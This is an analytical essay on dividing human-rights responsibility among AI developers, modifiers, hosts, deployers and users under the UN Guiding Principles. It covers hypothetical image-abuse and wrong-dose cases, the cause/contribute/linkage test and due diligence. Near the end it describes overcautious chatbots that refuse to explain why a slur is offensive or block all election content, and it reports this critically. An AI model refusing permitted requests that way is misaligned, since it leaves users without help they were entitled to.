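# Dividing Duties Among AI Developers, Deployers and Users Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights

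## The Guiding Principles and the AI supply chain

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are 31 principles, each with a commentary, about the harm that companies can do to human rights. They cover what governments must do to prevent that harm, what companies should do, and how the people harmed can get a remedy. The Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental body on human rights, endorsed them in June 2011.

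Several parties usually contribute to an AI product before anyone uses it. One organisation trains a general model, another adapts it to a task, someone else builds an app on it, and a school or hospital uses the app. Two hypothetical cases show how harm can arise in such a chain.

In the image case, a company releases an image-generating model that anyone can download, under a licence that bans sexual images of real people. An anonymous hobbyist trains it further to make such images and uploads the result to a site that hosts model files. A paid app runs the altered model, and one of the app's users makes a sexual image of a classmate.

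In the dosing case, a start-up further trains a company's downloadable language model to give medication advice, which unintentionally makes the model less cautious. A clinic deploys the product, and a patient is injured after taking a wrong dose it recommended.

### Where the Principles came from

An earlier UN attempt to set rules for companies had failed, as Ruggie (2011) recounts in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, his final report to the Council. An expert body had drafted "Norms" that would have bound companies directly under international law, with all the kinds of human rights duty that governments accept when they ratify treaties. The draft divided businesses and human rights advocates, few governments backed it, and the UN's Commission on Human Rights declined to act. In 2005 the Commission asked for a Special Representative to start again, and the job went to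 John Ruggie, a professor at Harvard.

Ruggie's brief was at first only to "identify and clarify" existing standards. In 2008 he made a single recommendation, that the Council support his "Protect, Respect and Remedy" framework. The Council welcomed it unanimously and gave him until 2011 to turn it into practical guidance. By then he had held 47 international consultations, and ten companies had tested the draft's due diligence provisions internally. Five others were trying out its ideas for handling complaints. *Business and human rights* (Ruggie, 2010) lists these five, which include a coal company in Colombia, a garment maker with a plant in Vietnam and Tesco's fruit supply chain in South Africa, but no software product. The Council unanimously endorsed the Guiding Principles in 2011 (IHRB, *Fifteen years on, the UN Guiding Principles on human rights matter*, 2026).

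The framework has three parts, which people in the field call pillars:

- **The state duty to protect.** Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), states must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by third parties, companies included. A state does not answer automatically for every private abuse. It breaches its duty when it fails to take those steps.
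- **The corporate responsibility to respect.** Companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should address the adverse impacts they have a part in. An adverse impact is a harm that removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy a human right. The main tool is due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and reporting such impacts.
- **Access to remedy.** People whose rights a company has harmed must be able to get an effective remedy, through courts or by other routes. That can mean an apology, compensation, rehabilitation or a guarantee that the harm will not recur. A company that caused the harm or contributed to it should help provide the remedy.

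The Guiding Principles address only states and businesses. Neither the hobbyist nor the user in the image case is a business, so the corporate responsibility does not apply to them. The state duty does cover abuse by them, because it extends to "third parties" in general, not only companies.

### Responsibility, legal duty and liability

The corporate responsibility applies to every company, whatever its size, sector or ownership. A start-up can meet it with simpler procedures than a multinational needs, but a small company whose impacts are severe needs measures to match, as the start-up in the dosing case does. The scope of a company's responsibility depends on the impact of its own activities and of its business relationships. Ruggie refused to base that scope on size, influence or profits. He argued in 2010 that if capacity set the scope, a rich company in a poor country would soon be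 running social services without a democratic mandate. The same reasoning weighs against giving the largest AI laboratories most of the responsibility simply because they can afford it.

No court enforces the Principles directly. They are not a treaty, so states cannot ratify them, and they create no new legal obligations, according to the UN human rights office's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014). The patient in the dosing case could not sue the clinic for breaching Principle 13. Governments have been negotiating a separate, binding treaty on business and human rights, but it is not close to completion. The consultations in May 2026 dealt with the preamble and Article 1, according to a statement by the civil society network ESCR-Net, *Defending the Original Mandate of the UN Binding Treaty* (2026).

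Three words that people often use interchangeably need keeping apart here.

Ruggie uses *responsibility* to mean a standard of expected conduct. He chose the word over "duty" to signal that international human rights law does not generally bind companies directly. A *legal duty* is an obligation imposed by law. Human rights treaties impose legal duties on states, while companies' legal duties come mostly from national or EU legislation. *Liability* means being legally answerable for a harm, typically by paying compensation.

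Responsibility, legal duty and liability can differ in practice. The start-up has a responsibility to the patient under the Principles whatever local law requires. It may also have a legal duty to test a medical product before selling it, and a regulator could fine it for skipping the tests even if no patient was harmed. Its liability to the patient depends on the compensation rules of the place where the patient sues. Under the commentary to Principle 17, a company should not assume that due diligence alone will absolve it of liability.

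Companies are expected to follow the Guiding Principles even though they are not legally binding. National law often contains parts of the corporate responsibility to respect human rights, and companies can write that responsibility into contracts that courts will enforce. Investors and customers can also punish a company that ignores it. The Principles are weakest when an injured person seeks compensation from an unwilling company. They are useful for AI because they give every business in the supply chain one set of expectations, including businesses that no AI statute names.

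UN bodies now routinely apply the Guiding Principles to AI. *UN Expert Group issues report clarifying application of Guiding Principles* (2025) presents a report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights on states and businesses that buy and deploy AI without developing it. In October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted, without a vote, its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, Yuval Shany notes that the preamble cites the Guiding Principles and calls for human rights due diligence, but finds that the resolution falls short in several ways.

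### From the data supplier to the affected person

The fullest account of who does what in the AI supply chain is *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) by BSR, a nonprofit consultancy that advises large technology companies. The assessment divides the chain into five roles, though BSR acknowledges that others divide it differently.

*Data suppliers* collect, filter, label and document the material that a model learns from. They, or the developer who instructs them, decide whether pornography stays in an image dataset. That decision is hard to reverse because retraining a large model is expensive.

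The *model developer* trains the original general-purpose model. It chooses the data and training method, tests the result, adds safeguards and decides how to release the model. It does not know how most people will use the model, which limits which safeguards make sense. BSR gives the example of the sentence "I will kill you", which a children's learning app should never produce but a fiction-writing tool may need to.

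The release decision matters more than any other for what follows. A trained model is, in essence, a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted until the outputs are useful. Some developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access through an API, a connection over which other companies' software sends requests and receives answers. The developer can then filter requests, update the model or close a customer's account. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anybody can download, run and alter. Researchers can examine it and small companies can build on it cheaply, but the developer no longer stands between the model and the people using it. BSR's judgement is that once someone has downloaded or re-released an altered model, the original developer can do almost nothing about it. (BSR calls such models "open source". The narrower term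 is safer, since a developer can publish weights while keeping the code and training data private.)

A *modifier* alters a model that someone else trained, usually by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. This changes the model's weights and therefore its behaviour. The start-up and the hobbyist are both modifiers. Some developers let customers fine-tune models through the API, so fine-tuning does not require open weights. In that case, the developer still runs the altered model and can switch it off.

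A *host* stores and distributes model files. It can set rules for uploads and take files down. None of BSR's five roles covers hosts.

The *application builder* turns a model into a product. It designs the interface, adds filters and tests the whole system for its intended use. It can also give customers a way to report faults. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the finished system into use, like the clinic. It decides which tasks the system gets, trains the staff and arranges for someone to check the output. The *user* is the individual who operates the system and types the requests.

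The *affected person* is at the end of the chain and may have made none of the decisions. The classmate in the image case never used the app. BSR gives a milder example in which a paralegal, the user, drafts court papers with an AI tool and the client bears the consequences.

This chain differs from the fruit and garment chains of Ruggie's trials in where the possible harm lies. A supermarket concerned about conditions on a farm can switch to another supplier. A model developer concerned about misuse has to deal with its customers, or with strangers who downloaded the model for free. The Principles cover clients as well as suppliers, but a company has far less leverage over a stranger who has a copy of the model.

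### Three maps with the same words

Companies often fill several roles at once. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is a data supplier, the model developer, the application builder and the deployer. A company's role therefore depends on the activity in question. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a voluntary document designed to fit with the Guiding Principles, likewise sorts businesses into three groups by what they do.

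The EU AI Act, a binding law, uses its own terms. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies six main categories of actor in Article 3. That article, available on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a *provider* as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". *Recital 97* distinguishes general-purpose models from AI systems, so training a model and selling a finished product are separate ways of becoming a provider. An annex listed by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, uses "downstream providers" for companies that build someone else's model into their own system.

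| Role in the chain | BSR | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Supplier | Group 1, suppliers of AI inputs | No defined role |
| Model developer | Foundation model developer | Group 2, design, development, deployment and operation | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Modifier | Downstream developer | Group 2 | Provider in some cases |
| Host | Not listed | Group 1 or 2, depending on what it does | Distributor, if the files count as an AI system |
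| Application builder | Downstream developer | Group 2 | Provider of an AI system |
| Deployer (the clinic) | Deployer | Group 3, users of the AI system | Deployer |
| User, acting privately | Individual user | None (the groups contain only enterprises) | No defined role |
| Affected person | Affected stakeholder, outside the five roles | Stakeholder | Affected person, with no role in the supply chain |

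The definitions conflict in the rows for deployer and user. BSR uses "deployer" for the business that faces the user, so OpenAI is the deployer of ChatGPT. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. OpenAI is therefore a provider under the Act when it offers ChatGPT to the public, and a law firm whose staff use ChatGPT is a deployer. The OECD uses "deploy" to mean making a system available, and notes in an endnote that the Act's "deployer" is closer to its own Group 3, the users.

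The meaning of "user" varies just as much. BSR uses it for an individual person, and the OECD uses it for a company. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's client note, glosses the Act's deployers as "users" and its providers as "developers". A reader of that note could think that the patient in the dosing case, who types a question at home, has duties under the Act, when the clinic has them. It is clearest to use "deployer" for the organisation that puts a finished system to work and "user" for the individual who operates it.

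### One harm, several choices

Even when the parties are correctly named, it is hard to say who did the harm in either case. In the image case, without the developer's release, the hobbyist has no model to alter, and without the hobbyist's changes, the app has no altered model to run. If the host refuses the file, the app must find it somewhere else. The user still has to decide to make the picture. No one in the chain acted alone in producing the image of the classmate, and several of them could have stopped it or made it harder to produce.

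Asking whose choice was necessary therefore identifies too many parties. It would include the developer who banned such images, the hobbyist who set out to make them possible, and even the electricity company. The Guiding Principles distinguish more finely between companies that cause an impact, those that contribute to it, and those that are only directly linked to it through a business relationship.

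The dosing case is harder in another way, because nobody wanted the harm. The start-up was in the best position to find out that its training had made the model less cautious. The clinic could have had a pharmacist check the doses, but it may not have known that it needed to. The original developer knew the model best but may never have heard of the start-up, since downloading the model for free requires no contact with the developer. BSR also found more generally that the companies closest to the use can see the risk best but often lack the money or technical skill to deal with it.

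Responsibility for prevention is divided in the same way. BSR points out that stopping a chatbot from producing hate speech may require new filters in the app, further fine-tuning of the underlying model and a cleaner dataset, and these tasks usually fall to three different companies. Harm can also extend beyond a single product. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, a summary of the High Commissioner's June 2026 report on AI, records a call for due diligence that can detect indirect and cumulative harm from several sources. When harm occurs, each party can blame someone else. In the image case, the developer can point to its licence, the host to whoever uploaded the file, and the app's provider to the user, while the person who altered the model is anonymous.

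## How involvement in a harm is judged

Whether a company caused an adverse impact, contributed to it or is only directly linked to it matters to the person harmed, because a company that is only linked need not help to put things right. In the image case, this distinction determines whether the classmate can expect such help from any company.

### A test in three questions

Principle 13 lists the three degrees of involvement, and the commentary to Principle 19 gives the proper response to each. A company can use the two together as a step-by-step test for any harm.

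The company first asks whether its own acts were enough to produce the harm. If they were, it caused the harm. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, explained in 2017 that the acts must be enough without those of clients or anyone else, and that failures to act also count. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a UN guide prepared with Ruggie, gives the examples of a restaurant that routinely discriminates against customers by race and a factory that exposes its workers to hazards without giving them safety equipment.

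If a company's own acts were not enough to cause the harm, it asks whether they enabled, encouraged or motivated someone else to cause it. If they did, the company contributed to the harm, whether alongside the other party or through them. Internet companies have been accused of this for giving user data to a government that then prosecuted dissidents. Buyers have been accused of it for changing orders at the last minute without adjusting the deadline or price, which pushed their suppliers into breaking labour standards.

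If the answer is still no, the company asks whether the harm is linked to its operations, products or services through a business relationship. For example, a clothing retailer is linked to child labour when its supplier breaches their contract by passing embroidery to children working at home.

| Involvement | What the company should do about the harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Stop it or prevent it | Provide it, alone or with others |
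| Contribute | Stop or prevent its own contribution, then use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm as far as possible | Provide it or cooperate in it |
| Directly linked | Use its leverage on the party responsible. How far to go depends on the strength of that leverage, how crucial the relationship is, how severe the abuse is and whether ending the relationship would itself harm people's rights | Not required, though the company may choose to help |

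A company's business relationships extend beyond its immediate customers and suppliers, so a model developer can be linked to a harm that its customer's customer caused. It is much less clear whether a developer has a business relationship with someone who downloads its model anonymously.

A relationship is not enough by itself, however, because OHCHR requires a link between the company's product and the harm. In the dosing case, the start-up is at least linked to the wrong dose. If the clinic also underpaid its cleaners, the start-up would not be linked to that harm, even though the clinic is its customer.

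A company that lacks leverage may still be involved in a harm. According to OHCHR, a company should first establish how it is involved and then work out what it can do. A developer that has published its model's weights and lost control of them may have few options left, but that does not determine whether it contributed to the harm.

### Where contribution ends and linkage begins

Most disputes concern the border between contribution and linkage, because a company that is only linked to a harm has no duty to remedy it. Ruggie's *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper* (2017) describes a continuum between the two. Where a company falls can depend on how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and the quality of the steps it took in response.

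The "should have known" standard prevents a company from benefiting by failing to look for risks. OHCHR gives the example of a bank that finances an infrastructure project with clear risks of forced displacement. If the bank knew or should have known of those risks and did not try to get its client to address them, it may have contributed to any displacement that follows.

Evidence that a harm from an AI product was foreseeable is often public. The OECD's examples of a foreseeable impact include numerous reports that bad actors have misused systems with similar functions. By that standard, a company that launches an image generator now can hardly claim that sexual images of real people were unforeseeable. The start-up in the dosing case has a better excuse, since it did not intend to make the model less cautious. But a test would have revealed the change, so the harm was foreseeable if a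 careful maker of medical software would have run one.

A company that foresees a harm contributes to it only if its conduct also makes the harm more likely, and OHCHR would exclude conduct with only a trivial or minor effect. The OECD explicitly requires a contribution to be "substantial". The Guiding Principles contain no such threshold, but OHCHR thinks the need for some causal effect leads to much the same result in practice. Under either approach, the electricity company in the image case is not a contributor. The app could not run without power, but supplying power to all customers does nothing noticeable to make this particular abuse more likely.

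One example in the United Nations guide, which dates from 2012, comes close to a general-purpose model. Medical institutions use scans to screen for female foetuses, which facilitates abortion in favour of boys. The guide lists this under linkage, as a case where the company behind the product may not have contributed, even though this form of selection would be impossible without the scanner and its maker can hardly be unaware of the practice. Evidently, a company that makes an ordinary product with a legitimate main use does not become a contributor each time a buyer misuses it. The guide says only "may not", however, and a manufacturer that advertised its scanners for choosing sons would be in a different position.

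A company's place on the continuum can also change after the sale. OHCHR says that if a bank learns of an abuse linked to its loan and takes no reasonable steps in response, others could eventually see the bank as facilitating the abuse, and therefore as contributing to it. Reasonable steps include raising the matter with the client's board, persuading other lenders to join in and making further finance conditional on the client correcting the problem.

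### Recruiting tools, chatbots and "undressing" apps

BSR gives the most detailed account of how the test applies to generative AI. In its view, deployers and users are the most likely to cause harm. Data suppliers and model developers seldom cause harm on their own, because several parties may contribute to it. A racial stereotype in an output, for example, may come partly from the dataset, partly from the model and partly from the app, and it may be impossible to identify a single cause. Copyright is an exception, because a supplier that puts protected works into a dataset infringes property rights by that act alone.

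BSR also thinks that companies in the AI chain will generally have at least a direct link to the harm, since the final product depends on each one's work. So most arguments will be about whether a company contributed to the harm.

Its example of causing harm is a company that screens applicants with a biased recruiting tool it designed, and the tool discriminates against members of minorities. The case is clear because the company is both developer and deployer, so the harm doesn't depend on anyone else's actions. If a vendor builds the tool and an employer uses it, the employer seems more likely to have caused the harm, because it turns the applicant away. The vendor then looks like a contributor, and how much it knew about the bias becomes relevant.

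An example of contribution is a developer that releases a chatbot without safety filters, which users then prompt to produce child sexual abuse material. The users commit the abuse, and the developer contributes by omitting the filters. BSR applies the same reasoning to a general image app that lets users make nude pictures of real people. The developer may be a contributor because the risk was reasonably foreseeable and it had no effective safeguard against it.

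BSR judges developers of apps designed to "undress" people in photographs more harshly, saying they can *cause* the harm because the apps violate privacy and dignity even when people use them exactly as intended. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of cause as acts that suffice on their own, since the app does nothing until someone uploads a photograph. On a strict reading, the user causes the harm and the developer contributes to it in about the most serious way possible. The distinction makes little difference to remedy, because the developer has a duty to remedy the harm in either case.

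The example does show that purpose matters. A chatbot is still useful after its developer adds filters, but an undressing app that effectively blocked undressing people would have no function left. The app in the image case runs a model that the hobbyist altered specifically to make sexual images of real people. It is therefore closer to the undressing app than to the general image app that lacks a filter, however its provider advertises it.

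For the cases in between, BSR asks whether a company *facilitates or enables* harm, by adding to the conditions that make it possible, or *incentivises or motivates* harm, by making a harmful use more likely. The first description is looser than OHCHR's. Releasing any capable image model adds to the conditions that make abusive images possible, so under that description alone every developer of such a model would be a contributor. In its assessment, BSR narrows the category mainly by considering the quality of a company's safeguards.

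### Customers who misuse a product

The OECD's 2026 guidance uses the same three degrees of involvement and lists the expectations for each in a chart taken from its 2018 general due diligence guidance. It illustrates them with invented companies, the most instructive of which sells software for monitoring workers.

Company X's system gathers data from cameras, emails and internal messages, and can flag staff who are tired or often speak badly of the firm. Company A, which has reportedly been fined for union-busting and covert monitoring, buys the system for a warehouse. It then uses the system's findings in deciding to dismiss people it believes are organising a union. In the OECD's view, Company X contributed to the harm because the system's intended use was likely to do harm and its design lacked sufficient safeguards. Company X had also supplied the system to a customer whose record made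 the harm more likely.

In another version of the scenario, the customer is an academic institution that gets access to the same system for a productivity study but also uses it on its own employees without their consent. This time Company X did not "substantially facilitate" the harm, because the use the institution had reported was unlikely to cause harm and nothing suggested that the institution was a risky customer.

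The software and its missing safeguards are the same in both versions, so the different outcome depends on what Company X could have known about the buyer. This reasoning is generous to Company X, because a tool that lets an employer monitor staff without their agreement is as open to this misuse by a university as by a warehouse, and a design fault ought to count whoever the customer is. The reasoning is also hard to apply to open-weight models, whose developers have no buyer's record to check or reported purpose to rely on because they chose to publish the weights.

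The other scenarios fall at the two ends of the scale. Company V trains a generative model partly on its customers' private data without properly telling them, and fails to stop the data leaking into outputs. Company V causes the harm to their privacy because it both developed and deploys the model. Company Y buys a set of labelled images to train a system that detects skin cancer. The workers who labelled the images report damage to their mental health, and their employer, Company B, offers them no support. Company Y is only directly linked to that harm, but the link may grow into a contribution over time if it keeps buying from Company B and does nothing.

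None of these scenarios covers a stranger who alters a general model and passes it on. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a civil society response, criticises the guidance for omitting many of AI's human and environmental risks but calls it a useful resource.

A company can cause or contribute to a harm even when a third party uses its product to do it, according to *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), a paper from OHCHR B-Tech, the UN human rights office's project on technology companies. Under the paper, companies should take all reasonable steps to ensure that how they design, promote, deploy, sell and license their products does not contribute to harm.

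A 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council likewise counts design, development, marketing, sale or licensing and deployment among a technology company's "own activities". The phrase matters because Principle 13 refers to causing or contributing to harm through a company's own activities. Under a narrower reading, close to one a group of banks once argued for, the phrase would cover only how a company treats its staff and runs its offices, and a model developer could never contribute to harm that others cause with its model.

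### How the banks tried to rule out contribution

The Thun Group was an informal group of ten large European banks, including UBS, Barclays and Deutsche Bank, that worked on the Guiding Principles with J.P. Morgan. It published its first paper in 2013. De Felice (2014) credited the paper with several good features but criticised it for avoiding the question of access to remedy. In January 2017 the group published a second paper, which it offered as a conceptual framework for the meaning and reach of Principle 13 (Thun Group of Banks, 2017).

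In that paper the banks asserted that they would generally cause or contribute to harm only through their own activities, such as their employment practices. In their view, if a client used a loan to evict a village, the bank would at most be directly linked to the harm, and so would owe the villagers no remedy. The banks also called for more due diligence on loans in closer "proximity" to harm, so a loan for a specific project needed more than a general corporate loan.

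Debevoise and Enodo's *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* (2017), a discussion draft from that February, describes the three terms as setting the expected scope of due diligence and remedy. The same month, organisations and individuals objected to the premises of the Thun Group banks' paper in an open letter to the banks, *Significant Concerns Regarding Thun Group Discussion Paper* (2017).

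Ruggie replied a week later that the banks' claim had "no basis" in the Principles, because it merged cause and contribution into one category and limited that category to the bank's internal affairs. A general corporate loan to a private prison company accused of severe abuses shows the problem with ranking by proximity. Because such a loan pays for no particular prison, the banks' scheme would call for only light scrutiny. Ruggie thought a bank that made the loan without a very deep investigation and strict conditions would be squarely in "contribution" territory.

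The campaign group BankTrack saw the paper as an apparent attempt to play down the banks' responsibilities, and asked OHCHR for advice. OHCHR published its 16-page answer a week before the banks met on 19 June to discuss their paper, according to BankTrack's *UN office publishes detailed human rights guidance for banks*. OHCHR confirmed that a bank's own activities include its decisions about clients, and that a bank can contribute to harm through a loan. Proximity does not limit a bank's responsibility, although it can indicate how much leverage the bank has. The office added that when a bank contributes to harm, its client keeps its own responsibility, including for remedy.

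At that June meeting the banks agreed to clarify parts of the paper, including their reading of Principle 13, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thun Group of Banks releases new Paper*. In December the Thun Group published a revised paper with a narrower title and a focus on direct linkage. The revised paper keeps proximity, now as an operational measure of how direct a link is.

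A model developer is in much the same position as a lender. Its product is general, it has many customers, and any harm happens at the end of a chain it did not design. The banking dispute settles that these features do not put a type of company or product in the linked category in advance. A developer therefore cannot show that it is only linked to a harm by pointing out that it sells API access or gives its weights away, just as a bank cannot do so by pointing to the type of loan. The form of release still matters in judging a particular harm, because it affects what the developer could foresee and prevent.

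### Whether safeguards can end the duty to remedy

BSR argues a company that might otherwise count as a contributor may instead be only "directly linked" to the harm if it carries out due diligence and puts safeguards in place to keep others from misusing its technology. This would make a large practical difference to victims, because a directly linked company has no duty to provide remedy or cooperate in it. In the image case, an app provider with decent filters that the user got round might have no such duty to the classmate.

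One of Ruggie's factors for judging a company's involvement in a harm is the quality of its mitigating steps. Ruggie also noticed that the imaginary banks in the Thun paper's case studies behaved better than the paper's theory required. Ruggie wrote that they seemed to act as if they might count as contributors "unless they took appropriate action". This implies that appropriate action can keep a company from counting as a contributor. The OECD also accepts that a company's involvement may change depending on how much its due diligence lowers the risk.

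The argument from causation is also sound. A company always contributes to a harm through somebody else's choice, so judging its involvement includes considering whether it made that choice easier or harder. If a chatbot refuses a request for abusive material and a determined user spends days finding a way round the refusal, the developer's part in the result is smaller than that of a developer with no filters. A rule that gave companies no credit for taking care would also be a poor incentive.

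The objection is that this lets a company's due diligence cancel out its part in causing a harm. Due diligence describes how a company behaved, whereas the duty to remedy depends on what happened to somebody. Under the United Nations guide, a company can do the right things beforehand and still owe remedy. If it is at risk of contributing to a harm, it should change the activity responsible, and if the harm happens anyway, it should take an active part in remedy. The guide also defines mitigation as reducing a harm, with any remaining harm then requiring remedy.

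BSR's reading is persuasive if the filtered app is compared with an unfiltered one, but it looks like an excuse if the comparison is with no app. Suppose that, without the app, ten people in a city would make a sexual image of someone they know. With an unfiltered version the number rises to a thousand, and with good filters it falls to a hundred. Compared with the unfiltered app, the filters prevent nine-tenths of the harm, and the provider can fairly call them effective. But ninety of the hundred remaining images would not exist without the app.

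The second comparison cannot be the only test, because then the maker of the ultrasound scanner would be a contributor too. But it has to count, since otherwise a company could release a very dangerous product, make it somewhat less dangerous and take credit for the difference. Under the OECD's wording, involvement changes with the degree to which a company's steps "decrease the risk of the impacts occurring". A thorough impact assessment that did not reduce the risk would not change the company's involvement, and neither would a licence clause that nobody obeys. The ban on sexual images in the developer's licence therefore counts only as far as it deterred people.

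The dosing case shows a further limit. Under the United Nations guide, a company can be directly linked to a harm only if it has a business relationship with another entity that caused it. In the image case, the user fits that description because they chose to make the picture. In the dosing case, nobody chose the harm. Suppose the original developer documented the model well, the start-up tested its version and the clinic trained its staff, and the patient still followed a wrong dose. If each company's diligence moved it down to "linked", all of them would be linked to a harm that no one had caused. That is contradictory, so at least one of them cannot be moved down to "linked" despite its diligence. The start-up is the obvious candidate, since it altered the model and its product recommended the dose. The clinic may be another, since it gave the patient access to the product.

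A more modest rule would keep most of the appeal of BSR's position, because careful companies would still owe less than careless ones. A company whose safeguards left it with no more than a trivial part in a harm would be linked to that harm. A company whose safeguards left it with a substantial part would still have a duty, but would owe less. OHCHR and the OECD already lean this way. OHCHR treats the level of a company's contribution as relevant to remedy, and the OECD expects a contributor to remedy its own contribution, which need not be the whole harm.

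Without a court to apply the test, each company would still make the first judgment about its own involvement, and it has an interest in finding its safeguards adequate. BSR's members include more than a hundred of the largest technology companies, among them Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Its reading may still be right, but its membership is a reason to ask for evidence of what the safeguards achieved.

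A finding of linkage can change. An app provider that had reasonable filters on the day a user made the picture of the classmate may have been only linked to that harm. Once the classmate complains, the provider knows how the user got past the filters. If it leaves the gap open, it will find it much harder to deny that it contributed to the next picture.

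## What developers, deployers and users should do to prevent harm

Under the Guiding Principles, a company should find out what harm it might do before anyone has to complain. Principles 17 to 21 describe this process, called due diligence. Principle 17 defines it, and the next four cover assessing impacts, acting on the findings, checking whether the action worked and telling outsiders about it.

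Ruggie wrote the Principles for every kind of business, so they don't mention chatbots or model weights. The OECD has since supplied much of the AI-specific detail in its guidance on responsible AI, published on 19 February 2026. Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, calls it the only government-backed framework that covers the whole AI value chain, a description that comes from the OECD's own website. More than 100 people from governments, companies, trade unions and civil society sat on the expert group behind it. The guidance offers its practical measures as examples for companies to choose from.

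The OECD sets out six steps and matches them to the Principles. The table applies the steps to the dosing case, in which the start-up is the application builder and the clinic is the deployer.

| Step (matching Principles) | Model developer | Application builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set policy and assign responsibility (15, 16) | Write rules on acceptable use and give the board oversight of AI risk | Decide who can stop a launch | Name a manager responsible for the AI the clinic buys |
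| 2. Find and assess harm (17, 18) | Identify the riskiest kinds of use and test for foreseeable misuse | Test the fine-tuned model on dosing questions | List every AI system in use and ask suppliers for their test results |
| 3. Stop, prevent or reduce it (19) | Release in stages, filter outputs, restrict access | Add filters and fixed safe answers, check customers | Have trained staff review the doses |
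| 4. Track results (20) | Collect reports of misuse and failures | Watch for changes in performance after launch | Record wrong doses and how staff caught them |
| 5. Communicate (21) | Publish known limits and unsuitable uses | Tell clinics what the fine-tuning changed | Tell patients that AI helped to produce the advice |
| 6. Help with remedy (22, 29–31) | If it caused or contributed to the injury | If it caused or contributed to the injury | If it caused or contributed to the injury |

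Companies should carry out the steps at the same time and keep repeating them. The OECD advises reviewing the risks after any significant change, such as the development of a new AI system. Fine-tuning a general model to give medication advice is a significant change, so the start-up cannot rely on tests the original developer ran before the fine-tuning.

### Finding the risk

The model developer knows the most about the technology but the least about any particular use of it. The OECD accepts that the developer of a general-purpose system may be linked to harm through hundreds or thousands of business relationships, and does not expect it to investigate each one. The developer should instead identify the general areas where the risk is greatest and start there.

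A company ranks risks by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is (scale), how many people it reaches (scope), and how far anyone can restore the victim's earlier situation (irremediability). One of the OECD's examples of a grave harm is someone using AI to make explicit images of a person for harassment and blackmail. Such misuse is also foreseeable, so the developer of an image tool would struggle to justify ranking it low.

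The OECD is vaguer about how to choose between a rare, severe harm and a frequent, milder one. It says a company should show that it is monitoring both and can respond to whichever it "considers most significant at that time", which leaves much to the company's judgment. Under Principle 24, which is firmer, companies should first address the most severe impacts and any that delay would make irreversible.

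Application builders know what their product is for, so they can test much more precisely. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) offers a method based on the Guiding Principles. The tester picks a task in which a model's output could affect someone's rights, designs measurements for it, and then interprets the results for each right. The tester uses the rate of bad outputs to estimate likelihood, a severity score to estimate scale, and differences between groups to estimate scope. The method does not measure remediability, because that depends on the organisation using the model.

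In their case study on political journalism, they had five models write about Donald Trump's false claim in a 2024 presidential debate that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They checked whether each model repeated the claim without marking it as false, omitted or downplayed it, or denied it without evidence.

The start-up could adapt this method quite cheaply. It could put the same few hundred dosing questions to the original model and its fine-tuned version, ask a pharmacist to grade each error by how dangerous it is, and compare the results for children, older patients and people with kidney disease. This should reveal any substantial loss of caution. One study of journalism cannot establish how well such a test would predict injuries in a clinic, but running the test would be much better than not testing at all.

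Developers should also assess their customers. The OECD suggests criteria that flag high-risk sales for further checks and let low-risk ones proceed, along with pay incentives for sales staff to follow this policy. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) recommends examining the customer's overall operations as well as the proposed use. A police force, for instance, has the power to restrict many rights whatever software it buys.

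A deployer may not know how many AI systems it has, so it should start by listing them. It should then ask the suppliers of risky systems which harms they identified, how they ranked them, what they did about them and whether it worked. If a supplier will not answer, the OECD suggests using academic studies, safety ratings or reports by campaign groups while continuing to press for the information.

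### Safeguards and acceptable risk

Developers can start preventing harm before they train a model. The OECD suggests that a developer unsure whether it can train a safe model at the planned scale should consider a smaller or weaker one. Later, the developer can release the model gradually as evidence about the risks comes in, limit how many outputs each user can generate, filter requests and write fixed answers to dangerous ones.

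BSR asks the developer to consider how releasing a model or restricting access to it could harm people's rights. The developer should also ask what leverage it would have to reduce or remedy harm from products built on the model. It needs to answer this before publishing the weights, because it gives up most of its leverage by publishing them.

For application builders, BSR recommends "human rights by design", which extends the practice of building in privacy and safety from the start. In the dosing case, the start-up might program a fixed response that sends questions about the most dangerous drugs to a pharmacist. BSR's main example for deployers is human oversight. The staff who check the outputs need training in how the system fails and a procedure for reporting what they find. They also need enough time, because a pharmacist who has ten seconds for each recommendation is unlikely to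 catch many errors.

Safeguards can themselves limit people's rights. BSR describes a chatbot that refuses to explain why a racial slur is offensive because the question contains the slur. BSR recommends that companies borrow the reasoning human rights courts use when rights conflict. This means asking whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, is necessary, is the least intrusive way to achieve that aim, treats people equally, and leaves them some other way to exercise the core of the restricted right.

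BSR applies this to chatbots that refuse questions about elections. Preventing false information about candidates is a legitimate aim, and voters can find the facts elsewhere. But a ban on all election content may go further than necessary if the chatbot can reliably give polling dates. Similarly, a medication product that refused every question about doses would be safe but would not help its users.

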